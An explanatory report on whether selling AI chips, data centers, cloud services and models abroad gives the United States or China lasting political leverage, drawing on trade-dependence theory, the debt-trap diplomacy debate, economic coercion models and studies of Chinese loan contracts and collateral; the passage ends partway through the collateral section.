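# Whether exporting AI computing infrastructure and models gives supplier countries lasting political leverage

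## What political leverage is and what AI suppliers export

The United States and China supply much of what other countries need to run artificial intelligence: chips, data centers, cloud services and the models themselves. Many officials in both countries treat these sales as foreign policy as well as business. They expect a government whose ministries, hospitals and companies run on another country's AI to be reluctant to oppose that country, and to remain so for years. The nearest large precedent is Chinese state lenders' financing of roads, ports and power plants abroad since 2000, which critics have long called a trap for the borrowers.

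Buyers and sellers already act on the expectation that AI exports bring leverage. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) describes a split inside the Trump administration between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who talks of getting China "addicted" to American chips, and a rival camp that wants to withhold them. European governments are paying for home-grown alternatives to American cloud services, which Fishman says Washington has not yet used as leverage.

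### What counts as leverage

Political leverage is the ability to make another government do what it would otherwise not do, by threatening a loss or offering a benefit. The main difficulty is knowing what that government would otherwise have done. For example, a government that buys American chips and keeps Chinese equipment out of its phone networks may do both because it fears China. If so, the two countries share an interest, and the chip sales gave the United States no influence it did not already have. Leverage also differs from goodwill. A government may side with a supplier out of gratitude or admiration, and the supplier benefits from that support but cannot compel it.

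Market share causes the most confusion, because it is easy to measure and looks like power. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13 percent of global imports, as Fishman points out, so a country shut out of the American market could still sell to nearly 90 percent of the world economy. President Trump expected other countries to give in when he announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, but Brazil and China both set records for total exports that year despite losing sales in the United States.

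Leverage also differs in when the supplier has it. Entry leverage exists before delivery, while the supplier can still refuse the deal or set conditions. According to *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026), the United States bundled access to chips with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment in the Gulf chip deals of May 2025. Cut-off leverage comes from the ability to withdraw something the buyer already relies on. When Washington re-imposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, for example, even foreign firms with no American presence had to consider the risk of penalties, because so much of world finance runs through the United States. Durable leverage survives being used and remains after the buyer has had time to find substitutes. For example, the dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves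 in 2022.

The dollar example is less reassuring for suppliers than it sounds. Fishman explains that the dollar gained at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen, which looked just as likely to be used as weapons, so switching among them offered no protection. The freeze also did not get Russia out of Ukraine, so a supplier can keep its position and still not get what it wanted from it.

### Dependence, and the time it takes to escape it

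The classic account of trade as a source of power is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman reasoned that any sovereign state can stop its trade with another. If stopping would hurt the partner far more than itself, the state can threaten to do so, and may never need to make the threat explicit. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

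Hirschman called this the influence effect. Its strength depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to find other customers and suppliers, and which domestic groups live off the trade. A Bulgarian exporter whose only customer was German would argue for friendship with Germany even if Germany had threatened nobody. This influence isn't leverage in the strict sense, because nobody makes a threat or an offer, but it could well last longer than either.

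Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which a state uses trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases toward reliable partners, which makes it harder to coerce. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a column carried by interest.co.nz, sees the same effect in today's stockpiles of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is the harm a country suffers before it changes any policy, and vulnerability is the harm it still suffers after adjusting as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo. If one of them can turn to domestic wells at moderate cost, it is much less vulnerable, and an exporter has much less leverage over it.

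Two of Fishman's cases show that the initial severity of a shortage does not determine how long the supplier's leverage lasts. In January 2020 the United States bought roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China kept its masks for domestic use, American stores ran out. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, so China could not have used the shortage as leverage for long. China also refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, and that dependence takes longer to escape. A typical mining project takes nine years to reach production, and even the American treasury secretary's optimistic forecast is two years.

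### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman analyzed pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, examine the networks through which many countries deal with one another. They argue that these networks tend to develop a few large hubs. Their best example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. Each bank that joined made it more useful to the next, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted cheaper and safer messaging than telex, but they unintentionally gave a tool of statecraft to any government with authority over the hub.

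Such a government can cut others off from the hub or penalize their use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor what passes through the hub to learn what adversaries are buying, planning or saying. This is the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

To use a hub for leverage, a government needs legal or physical jurisdiction over it and the laws and agencies to give it orders, so location alone is not enough. Where hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States and its allies could both gather information from financial messaging and shut other states out of it. On the internet, the United States could gather information from the big American companies but had no domestic institutions for ordering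 them to shut other states out.

Scholars disagree about whether such positions last. Keohane and Nye expected lopsided networks to even out over time as new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman think hubs reinforce themselves, though they limit the claim to the short and medium term. Payment systems offer some evidence for each view. China began building its own system, CIPS, after the United States sanctioned Russia in 2014, and about 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part. Fishman does not think CIPS seriously challenges the dollar, and sees it as insurance that China could scale up in a crisis.

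Ereli calls the computing power behind AI almost a textbook case of both effects. That seems right for cloud services, since the customer's data and requests pass through the provider's machines. It fits chip sales less well, because shipping a processor to a buyer's own building doesn't by itself let the seller see what the buyer computes on it. That relationship is closer to the dependence between trading partners that Hirschman described, in which one relies on the other.

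### How much a threat can extract

A simple formula, made for this text as an illustration and taken from none of these works, puts a ceiling on what a cut-off threat can be worth. Let *d* be the buyer's loss per month without the supplier, *T* the number of months it needs to replace the supplier, and *S* the one-off cost of switching, such as new equipment and retraining. A buyer that refuses a demand loses *d* each month for *T* months, pays *S*, and is then back roughly where it began. So it should never concede more than about

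*d × T + S*

A hypothetical tax authority runs on a foreign cloud. Losing the service would cost it $20 million a month, replacing it would take 18 months, and moving would cost $150 million. The ceiling is $510 million. If the authority keeps a tested copy of its systems with another company and can switch in three months, the ceiling drops to $210 million, or less if it has already paid part of the moving cost. In these terms, leverage lasts only if the replacement time, *T*, stays long even while the buyer works to shorten it.

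The formula is incomplete. If the substitute is permanently worse, the loss never quite ends, which Keohane and Nye call vulnerability, and the ceiling is higher than the formula suggests. Governments also care about things they cannot price, such as an army's access to intelligence. The price of the withheld good is also a poor guide to *d*. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that raw materials and components far up the supply chain are such a small part of the final cost that even a steep price rise hardly matters. Losing the input altogether does hurt, because production stops.

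A supplier that carries out a threat loses revenue and frightens its other customers, so a credible threat also requires that the supplier expect to gain more than it loses. American tariffs on Canada show how a threat can fail this test. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot move its pipelines. But one estimate that Fishman cites put the cost of a 25 percent tariff at about $700 per American household, and the United States exempted most Canadian goods. By December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1 percent.

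Chinese rare earths are the opposite case. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one of them, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion in output. Beijing would therefore lose very little revenue by carrying out a threat to cut off supply, but the low cost is only half of the condition. Beijing must also benefit, and damage to the American economy does not in itself benefit China. If the United States refused to give way, the benefit would have to come from something else, perhaps the example set for other governments.

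Fishman uses the word chokepoint only for markets in which one country or a group of close allies holds a near monopoly, substitutes are unavailable in the short term, and the controlling side can cut others off with little harm to itself. In its broader sense, a chokepoint is any position in a network or supply chain from which one state can deny others access.

### The AI stack

An AI service rests on several layers, which the industry calls a stack. The bottom layer is chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. Data centers house them by the tens of thousands and supply power and cooling. Cloud companies rent out that computing capacity, so a customer on one continent can use machines on another. Models are the programs that developers train on these machines to produce text, images or decisions. Applications, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting benefit claims, let people use the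 models.

Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated the supply of each part of this chain is. The index adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, so a market with only one seller scores 10,000. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of the leading models scores about 1,150 and cloud platforms score 1,410. The fast memory that AI chips need scores 4,174, and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because they all come from the Dutch company ASML.

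Counting companies can mislead, however, when the question is about governments. Four American firms, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, hold over 70 percent of the world cloud market by Fishman's figures. If Washington could give orders to all four, a foreign customer would in effect face a single seller with that share, and the index would be at least 4,900. Whether it could depends on the domestic institutions that Farrell and Newman emphasize. In chips, a company's market share can instead overstate its government's control. The American company Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, but the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. An American promise to supply chips, or a threat to stop, therefore depends on what Taiwan and the Netherlands allow to continue.

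Cut-off leverage over a model depends greatly on whether the model is closed or open-weight. Users reach a closed model only through servers run by its developer or a cloud company, which can cut off their access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it without the developer. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, accepts that open-weight releases make the market easier to enter but stresses that users still need advanced chips, often a large cloud provider, and a way to get the product to people. Control of one layer can also strengthen a company's position in others. A company that owns a cloud, for example, can reserve scarce processors for itself, give developers cloud credits, and build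 its own model into office software that its customers already use.

### The scale of Chinese lending

A policy bank is a state-owned bank that lends to serve government aims. China's two main ones for overseas work are China Development Bank and China Eximbank, which often finance projects that Chinese companies then build. Many other Chinese state bodies also lend abroad. AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary, traced loans and grants worth $2.2 trillion from 1,193 Chinese state donors and creditors between 2000 and 2023 (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Chasing China*). Over that period, China lent $35 for every dollar it gave away.

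China's best-known loans are for infrastructure projects in countries that joined the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's program of building abroad, but these projects received only about 20 percent of Chinese overseas lending between 2014 and 2023, or $249 billion. The share of the portfolio going to low-income and lower-middle-income countries fell from 88 percent in 2000 to 24 percent in 2023. Parks and colleagues conclude that Beijing wants to be the creditor "no one can afford to alienate or antagonize", but this conclusion is about China's aims and doesn't establish what borrowers did. The largest borrower is the United States, with more than $200 billion, and they judge that many of those loans were simply meant to make money.

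## The main positions and where they disagree

Writers take three main positions on whether supplying a country's infrastructure brings lasting leverage. Some argue that infrastructure binds the buyer to the supplier, probably for decades. Skeptics reply that the supplier never had much power, or that it loses what it had once construction ends. A group of economists thinks the power is real but depends on what the supplier controls, what else the buyer could use, and how freely the supplier makes threats. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best support for the skeptics comes from people who want the United States to export more.

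### Infrastructure binds its buyers

The American government adopted this position in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which urged the United States to turn its lead in chips, data centers and models into an "enduring global alliance". The plan warned that countries unable to get American technology would turn to America's rivals. The government set up the American AI Exports Program to sell complete packages of AI technology abroad.

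*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) makes a detailed case for exporting AI infrastructure. Janet Egan, a former Australian official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that customers can switch software and most models fairly easily. But a data center requires a huge investment in buildings, power supply and specialized chips, and she expects the cost of replacing these to deter most countries and companies from changing supplier. In her view, the choices they make now will therefore shape who supplies them for decades. The supplier can write the rules on acceptable use, security and monitoring, and a government whose critical systems run on the supplier's equipment will hesitate to oppose the supplier's country.

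Egan models that last step on American control of dollar finance. In 2012 the United States used its influence over the payment-messaging cooperative SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, and many people credit this with bringing Iran to the nuclear agreement of 2015. The example is strong because a government made concessions on something it cared about a great deal. But it took three years, and the United States needed European help.

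Her examples of Chinese coercion fit the argument less well. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, Beijing restricted imports of Norwegian salmon, whose share of China's salmon imports fell from about 90 percent to less than 30 percent by 2013. In 2020 Beijing banned Australian rock lobster after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Beijing clearly will punish governments through trade, but in both cases it did so by refusing to buy, which is a different kind of leverage from that of a data center supplier.

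The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei is a closer precedent. Huawei had already installed much of its equipment around the world when American and British officials concluded that they could not protect a 5G phone network from the company that supplied it. Both countries then began removing the equipment. The British operator BT estimated its cost at about $646 million over five years, and in late 2024 the US Congress authorized another $3 billion for rural operators that had still not finished. Huawei still makes about 30 percent of the world's telecommunications equipment. Egan reads this as a warning to act early with AI. It is also evidence that a rich country can slowly replace a foreign supplier at a cost its companies can afford.

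In July 2026, Cronin and Lai's *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* applied similar reasoning to Chinese exports. Patrick Cronin holds the Asia-Pacific security chair at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. He and Lai argue that if the Belt and Road Initiative created a debt trap, China's AI exports could create a far more serious "tech trap". Beijing has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it would support with training, technical standards, open-weight models and help with infrastructure. Chinese models would run on machines that Chinese firms had built to Chinese standards. Cronin and Lai expect this to create "lasting political leverage" as well as commercial dependence. They point to Indonesia, which usually avoids taking sides in the technology rivalry but quickly endorsed the new organization, and where Huawei already dominates the 5G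 network. An endorsement requires little of Indonesia, though, and the government may simply have liked the offer.

These writers rely on four mechanisms, the most obvious of which is the difficulty of switching suppliers. A country that buys only a data center from China can get its models from another country. If it also buys Chinese cloud services, digital identity systems and payment systems, replacing one may mean replacing several, because they work together.

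Training a country's staff can tie it to a supplier without any threat. In War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), Kody McKinley, a veteran of US Army special operations, argues that scholarships, joint laboratories and cloud credits get researchers in the Gulf states used to American tools, and that this habit becomes long-term alignment. An engineer who has spent ten years on one company's cloud has a reason to recommend it, much as Hirschman's Bulgarian exporter had a reason to favor Germany.

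Egan expects that if allies adopt American models, programming interfaces and safety practices, these will become the standard by default. The next system a ministry buys would then have to work with the ones it already runs.

Finally, the supplier may be able to deny service or observe how customers use it. McKinley describes model access, data location and administrator privileges as levers that the American side can audit or revoke. He wants contracts that automatically cut a customer's computing quota if a banned vendor touches the system. Egan worries about the same powers in Chinese hands. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to help the intelligence services on request. She adds that AI systems are so opaque that Beijing could cause a malfunction and pass it off as a technical fault. But secret sabotage would make poor leverage, because a government can give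 in to a demand only if it knows who is making it.

Cronin and Lai's argument is weak in how it treats the two suppliers. They want Washington to respond with AI Spark, an emerging initiative that could offer partners the whole stack, from chips and small nuclear reactors to training and technical standards. They write that the aim is to help countries avoid dependence, yet they also expect the first movers in AI infrastructure to have enduring influence. If a full stack from China traps the buyer, an American one should too. The differences they name, such as private companies and democratic allies, concern how the United States would behave, which a buyer would have to predict decades ahead.

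### Leverage is weak or wears out

Much of the skeptics' case grew out of the dispute over debt-trap diplomacy, the alleged practice of lending a country more than it can repay to gain assets or political concessions. The Indian academic Brahma Chellaney coined the term in *China's debt-trap diplomacy* (The Strategist, January 2017). He argues that China makes huge loans for projects in strategically placed countries. Many of the projects lose money, which he thinks suits Beijing because heavier debt gives it more leverage. When the borrower can't pay, he writes, China either takes a stake in the project or postpones repayment in exchange for more construction contracts, so the borrower never escapes the debt. He also says China has used its influence to make Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Thailand block a united Southeast Asian stand on the South China Sea.

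Chellaney's main case was Sri Lanka. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency there in 2015 after promising to free the country from Chinese debt, and he suspended major Chinese projects. By Chellaney's account, he later let them restart, including the $1.4 billion Colombo Port City, because he needed new credit and more time to repay old loans. When Sri Lanka handed over its port at Hambantota to a Chinese company on a 99-year lease in December 2017, Chellaney (2017) called it proof of how effective the method was. Sirisena's reversal is better evidence of leverage than the more famous port handover, if Chellaney is right about its cause, because a president gave up a policy on which he had just won an election.

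American officials soon adopted the charge. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson spoke of "predatory economics" in October 2017, and a year later Vice President Mike Pence accused China of using debt to obtain a forward naval base in Sri Lanka.

Scholars of Chinese lending objected to the idea of debt-trap diplomacy. In a 2020 article, Deborah Bräutigam of Johns Hopkins University called it a "meme" and attributed its spread to anxiety about China's rise. She and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School later wrote that their research had found no case of China seizing an asset from any country. Jones and Hameiri (2020) went further in *Debunking the Myth of 'Debt-trap Diplomacy'*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, and argued that China's lending system could not carry out such a plan.

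Their first reason is economic. By 2012 the return on infrastructure inside China had fallen to 3.1 percent, less than the cost of capital, and most basic industries had 20 to 30 percent more capacity than they needed. So Chinese state companies went abroad to find work.

The system that finances them is also badly fragmented. A loan typically begins when a foreign government applies to the commerce ministry's officials at the Chinese embassy, often because a Chinese construction company has lobbied it. The ministry consults more than 20 other agencies. The policy bank that provides the money mainly wants to be repaid, and the foreign ministry has so little influence that one of its researchers told Jones and Hameiri it had a "fake role". State companies can even stall projects that leaders want. Beijing directed some to build nuclear plants in Romania as a showpiece of the Belt and Road,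 but they didn't, because they doubted the plants would be profitable.

This is good evidence against a planned trap but weaker evidence against leverage, since a loan that a bank made for profit can still let Beijing pressure the borrower later. Jones and Hameiri themselves accept that top leaders steer support toward countries they want closer relations with.

Their evidence about borrowers bears more directly on leverage. Tanzania canceled a $10 billion port, Nepal canceled two hydropower dams, and Sierra Leone dropped an airport. Myanmar cut the port of Kyaukpyu from ten berths to two, which reduced the cost from $7.3 billion to $1.3 billion. Borrowers were clearly able to refuse Chinese projects, but they mainly refused ones that Chinese companies had yet to build. These cases therefore show the limits of China's entry leverage, but are much weaker evidence about its leverage over a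 government that already owes the money.

To argue that leverage fades after delivery, skeptics can draw on the "obsolescing bargain," which the economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. Before a mining company invests, it is in a strong position because it has the capital and know-how, it could go to another country, and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable. The host government therefore offers low taxes and a long concession. Once the mine is running, the company can't take it away, the risk has largely passed, and local engineers have learned how to operate it. The host can then use its stronger position to raise taxes, demand a share of ownership or nationalize the mine.

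Loans are similar. Darren Lim of the Australian National University said in 2019 that much of the leverage in Chinese lending passes to the borrower once the lender has paid out the money. The lender can refuse to lend again, but it cannot easily repossess a road it has financed.

Skeptics add that coercion drives buyers away, and some of the evidence for this comes from advocates of American exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion divided the world into three tiers. America's closest allies could buy advanced chips almost without restriction, while China and Russia could buy none. Companies in a large middle group of countries faced limits, which Washington would relax if they met security standards and got rid of Chinese technology. Governments that considered themselves friends of the United States were angry at being ranked.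 The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May, but Egan writes that it had already served as a warning to the world, and that even close allies were calling for computing capacity from outside the United States.

McKinley describes something similar in the Gulf. A 2023 executive order by President Biden led to extra disclosures and reviews for foreign customers of American clouds, while Huawei offered data centers in Riyadh with fewer U.S.-related checks. Some customers then treated Huawei's platform as the practical first choice, and others used it to bargain for better terms. He calls this a tilt in purchasing and "not a documented wave of migrations". So far, the evidence shows only complaints and hedging, which is not enough to support the skeptics' claim.

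### Leverage depends on the layer, the alternatives and restraint

Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, economists at Yale, Stanford and Columbia, have built a series of models in which a dominant state has real power and can also lose it. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger 2026) traces that power to the state's ability to coordinate threats across otherwise unrelated relationships. A foreign company that breaks its word to one American supplier would normally lose only that supplier. If Washington can arrange for it to lose access to dollar payments and semiconductors as well, the company stands to lose much more.

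They apply the idea to the Belt and Road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain $100 million by defaulting on a Chinese loan. Losing future loans would cost it only $80 million, so a bank with no other threat should not lend that much. If default also ended a trade with China worth $60 million to the borrower, the total loss would be $140 million and the loan would be safe. The borrower benefits because it can borrow more. China can claim part of that benefit through higher interest, higher prices for its goods, or a political concession, such as a promise not to recognize Taiwan. The borrower agrees as long as the whole arrangement still leaves it better off.

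This is close to the reverse of Chellaney's debt trap, in which the borrower gives in because the project failed and it cannot pay. The borrower in the model gives in to keep its profitable dealings with China. Clayton and his co-authors also warn against judging Chinese lending by the loans alone, since the return may come through trade or diplomacy. But their example is theoretical and offers no evidence that Beijing has struck such bargains.

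Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, add the buyers' response. In their model, buyers' governments first decide whether to subsidize domestic alternatives or restrict the dominant state's services. The dominant state then makes foreign companies a take-it-or-leave-it offer to meet its demands or lose access. The most a company will give up is the difference between what it would earn with access and without it. The dominant state can widen that difference by improving its own product or by making the alternatives worse. The economists suggest that China may gain leverage by keeping its manufactured exports cheap, because low prices discourage other countries from building up their own factories.

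How much a buyer loses depends heavily on how much of the supply the dominant state controls. If it withdraws its share of some input, the effective price of that input from abroad rises by a factor of

*(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))*

Here *ω* is the dominant state's share of the buyer's foreign spending on the input, and *σ* is higher when the buyer can more easily replace one country's version with another's. Clayton and colleagues use a *σ* of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for the average of other goods and services. At those values, losing a supplier that controls 90 percent of foreign financial services makes them about 19 times as expensive, compared with about 8 times if the supplier controls 80 percent. For the other goods and services, the factors are only about 1.6 and 1.4. A buyer with good domestic suppliers suffers less in every case.

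A small alternative can therefore remove a large part of a supplier's power. In this model, a Chinese payment system with 10 percent of the world market would greatly weaken the United States' leverage, because a small or medium-sized country could fall back on it under pressure. The usual view in Washington is that such a system would hardly matter beside the dollar. China would not gain the power that the United States lost, since a supplier with 10 percent of the market has little to threaten with.

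The estimates cover trade and finance in 2019, when American power came largely from finance and nearly all of China's came from manufacturing. They do not cover AI, and nobody can simply assume a value of *σ* for cloud services or chips. The reasoning still explains why it matters which layer of the supply chain a country controls. Several companies compete to supply models and clouds, but only one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Further up the chain, a single country can dominate. Akimitsu finds that one country produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, and that reserves of critical minerals are less concentrated than refining. The monopolies come from where countries built refineries, so other countries could in principle build their own.

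Restraint matters because buyers plan for coercion before it happens. In the simplest version of the model, the dominant state always takes everything the buyer gains from using its service. A government that foresees this has no reason to let its companies use the service, so it bans the service and subsidizes a domestic one. Every other government does the same, and the dominant state ends up with no power. The three economists call this outcome extreme, and their fuller model predicts only a tendency in that direction.

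Governments can reduce their dependence too much, even if they don't end it entirely. A government that leaves a payment network protects its own companies but makes the network less useful for other countries, which gives them more reason to leave too. Because each government ignores the harm it does to the rest, together they spend more on independence and give up more trade than they would if they decided jointly.

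A dominant state can prevent some of this by limiting itself. If it credibly promises to take only a small, fixed share of what its customers gain, they keep using its services, and it collects more than it would by demanding everything. The economists see institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly as a way for a powerful country to make this promise believable. They think both Beijing and Washington have become less committed to these institutions' rules, which would help explain why so many governments are now spending on economic security.

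A companion paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), examines whom a dominant state should threaten. In its hypothetical example, the United States wants Huawei equipment out of a small European country. Each company that drops Huawei makes the equipment less useful to the others, but no company considers that effect when it decides whether to comply. The United States can exploit this by pressing companies one at a time. The country's government would consider the effect and resist harder, but a threat to its chemical industry might persuade it to change the rules for its phone companies. A supplier country may therefore get much of what it wants from another country's firms even if that country's government concedes nothing.

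Some assumptions in these models favor the dominant state. It acts last, and it loses nothing by punishing a single company because each company is tiny, whereas it would lose a lot by cutting off a whole country. The models also include only one coercive power, but both the United States and China sell AI, so a buyer threatened by one can turn to the other.

### What divides them

The oldest disagreement is over whether Chinese lending produced coercion. Bräutigam, Rithmire, Jones and Hameiri have shown that the strongest version of the debt-trap thesis lacks evidence, but seizing assets is only one way a lender can benefit. The loans gave China leverage if they changed decisions that Beijing cared about. Cambodia sided with China over the South China Sea, but it might have done so without owing China anything. The work on joint threats also suggests looking beyond the countries that defaulted.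 If borrowers concede to protect a profitable relationship, the clearest cases of leverage may be countries that repaid on time.

The positions also differ on whether dependence on AI is different in kind from debt. Vernon's bargain shifts against the investor because the investor has already handed over most of what it had to offer. A company that sells cloud services provides them continuously and can stop. Those who think infrastructure gives suppliers lasting leverage can therefore accept the skeptics' arguments about roads and ports and still expect data centers to be different. Skeptics reply that some AI exports resemble Vernon's mines. Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model and installed chips in its own building, the supplier has much less left to withhold, at least until the government needs the next generation.

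It is harder to settle whether using leverage destroys it, because each side can point to a case. The United States cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian reserves in 2022, and the dollar is still dominant. The diffusion framework lasted only four months and led friendly countries to look for alternatives. These outcomes may be compatible, because buyers of dollars had no safer option, while buyers of AI may think they have one. In the fragmentation model, a supplier can also lose customers without carrying out a threat, since a government may start building alternatives as soon as it stops trusting the supplier's restraint. Looking only at what buyers did after a cut-off would miss those who prepared for one.

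The last disagreement is over whether buyers can afford to escape their dependence on a foreign supplier. Egan doubts it because she is considering the replacement of entire data centers. Clayton and colleagues are more hopeful because they ask how much protection a modest second supplier would give. They could both be right about the same country. Keeping a tax office and a hospital network running on a second cloud during a dispute costs far less than replacing every foreign data center, and it may be enough to make a threat not worth carrying out. This works only where a second supplier exists, and there is still only one for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

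## What Chinese loan contracts allow and what lenders did when borrowers could not pay

Chinese lenders and their borrowers do not normally publish their loan contracts, so for years people argued about the terms without having read them. For *How China Lends*, Gelpern, Horn and colleagues (2022) collected the full texts of 100 contracts that Chinese state lenders signed with 24 developing countries between 2000 and 2020. The contracts, worth a total of $36.6 billion, came from parliamentary websites, official registers and other public sources.

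To find out which terms were unusual, the researchers compared these contracts with 142 that Cameroon had signed with 28 other lenders, including commercial banks, other governments and institutions such as the World Bank. Cameroon was the only developing country they knew of that had published its project loans from every kind of foreign lender. Because all 142 contracts came from one country, differences between the two sets could have reflected something about Cameroon, but the main findings held when the researchers compared only loans to Cameroon.

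A bigger weakness is that the Chinese sample covers only about 5 percent of Chinese lending and consists of whatever contracts happened to be public. Only eight of the contracts came from China Development Bank, which uses the most political terms. However, each Chinese lender uses much the same template for every borrower, so even a few of its contracts show a good deal about the rest.

### Clauses that could carry political pressure

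A loan contract lists events of default, such as a missed payment, that entitle the lender to demand the whole debt at once. When China Development Bank lends alone, its contracts also list a break in diplomatic relations between China and the borrower. Gelpern and colleagues attribute this clause to all eight of the bank's contracts, but according to their own footnote, two loans that the bank made jointly with Chinese commercial banks lack it. If Ecuador had broken off relations after borrowing $1.5 billion from the bank in 2016, the bank could have demanded immediate repayment. In practice the clause mainly discourages borrowers from recognizing Taiwan, since Beijing does not keep relations with governments that do. Two contracts from India's export-import bank have a similar clause.

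Some of China Development Bank's contracts also make it a default for the borrower's government to act against "a PRC entity", a term that covers a wide range of Chinese organizations. The researchers give the share of the bank's contracts with this clause as half in one passage and three out of seven in another. Ecuador's 2010 contract ruled out expropriation, and also any action that would put a Chinese entity at a disadvantage unless the action applied generally in Ecuador. In principle, a dispute with a Chinese mining company could have led the bank to call in its loan, even if the bank had no stake in the mine. None of the 142 comparison contracts has such a clause.

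More than 90 percent of the Chinese contracts let the lender demand early repayment after certain changes of law or policy in either country. The usual wording is much narrower than a veto over the borrower's policies. China Eximbank's standard clause applies only if the change makes it impossible for one side to carry out the contract. Commercial banks use similar clauses to protect themselves against new sanctions or banking rules. Unlike a private bank, however, a Chinese state lender is owned by the government that could make the change letting it out of the contract. Four of the five loans that China Eximbank made on roughly commercial terms go further and let the bank demand repayment if it decides that the loan is contrary to "any directive of any agency", so an order from a Chinese ministry might be enough.

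Other clauses affect what happens when a borrower cannot pay. Nearly three-quarters of the contracts forbid the borrower to seek the kind of debt relief it negotiates with the Paris Club, a group of mainly Western governments that restructure debts jointly. Since 2014, China Eximbank's contracts have also required borrowers to keep the terms secret. Both clauses help a Chinese lender deal with each borrower alone. A court in London or New York would probably not enforce the promise to stay out of joint restructuring, but a borrower may still hesitate to break it if the lender controls one of its bank accounts.

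### Known uses of the clauses

Gelpern and colleagues did not study enforcement systematically. They report no case of a lender using the diplomatic clause, but they describe a case in which a related clause changed a government's policy. Argentina had borrowed $4.7 billion from three Chinese state banks to build two hydroelectric dams in Patagonia. China Development Bank was also lending it $2 billion for the Belgrano Cargas freight railway, under a contract that let the bank cancel the railway loan if the dam loan fell through. A new Argentine government tried to cancel the dams on environmental grounds. In March 2016 the bank wrote to the government, threatening to cancel the railway loan, and the government quickly dropped its attempt to cancel the dams.

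This was leverage, and it complicates the skeptics' claim that power passes to the borrower once it has the money. Argentina had signed both contracts, but the railway was unfinished, so the bank still had something to withhold. But the bank used its power to rescue a Chinese-financed construction project and asked for no foreign policy concessions. Argentina later negotiated a smaller version of the dams.

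The other known case was about secrecy. After investigative journalists released a video revealing the terms of an oil-backed loan to Ecuador, China Development Bank's representative there complained to the finance ministry. He asked for an investigation into the leak and hinted that the bank might withhold future loans. This was entry leverage, which a lender regains each time a borrower needs another loan.

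Two cases are not many, but the confidentiality rules could easily have hidden a successful threat. A clause may also deter a government without anyone mentioning it. But lenders don't always use their rights. Russia lent Ukraine money in 2013 on terms that apparently let it demand early repayment once Ukraine fell behind on its gas bills. Even Russia waited until Ukraine had stopped paying the loan itself.

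### How the collateral works

The right to demand early repayment is of little use if the lender cannot collect, so Chinese state lenders secured many of their loans. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 620 secured loans to governments, state companies and other publicly backed borrowers in 57 developing countries between 2000 and 2021. These loans totaled $418 billion, or 46 percent of the $911 billion that Chinese lenders committed to such borrowers, in 2021 dollars.

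Foreign currency passing through lender-controlled accounts backed 79 percent of the secured lending. Land and buildings backed only 5 percent, although many people think ports and airports are the security for these loans.

Suppose an oil-exporting country's finance ministry borrows from a Chinese policy bank to build roads. The country's state oil company separately agrees to sell oil to a Chinese state importer, often for 10 to 30 years. All four parties then sign an agreement that the importer will pay for the oil into a special account, usually in China, instead of paying the seller directly. Of the 306 loans whose accounts researchers could locate, 79 percent used banks chartered in China, and in 74 percent a policy bank both made the loan and held the account.

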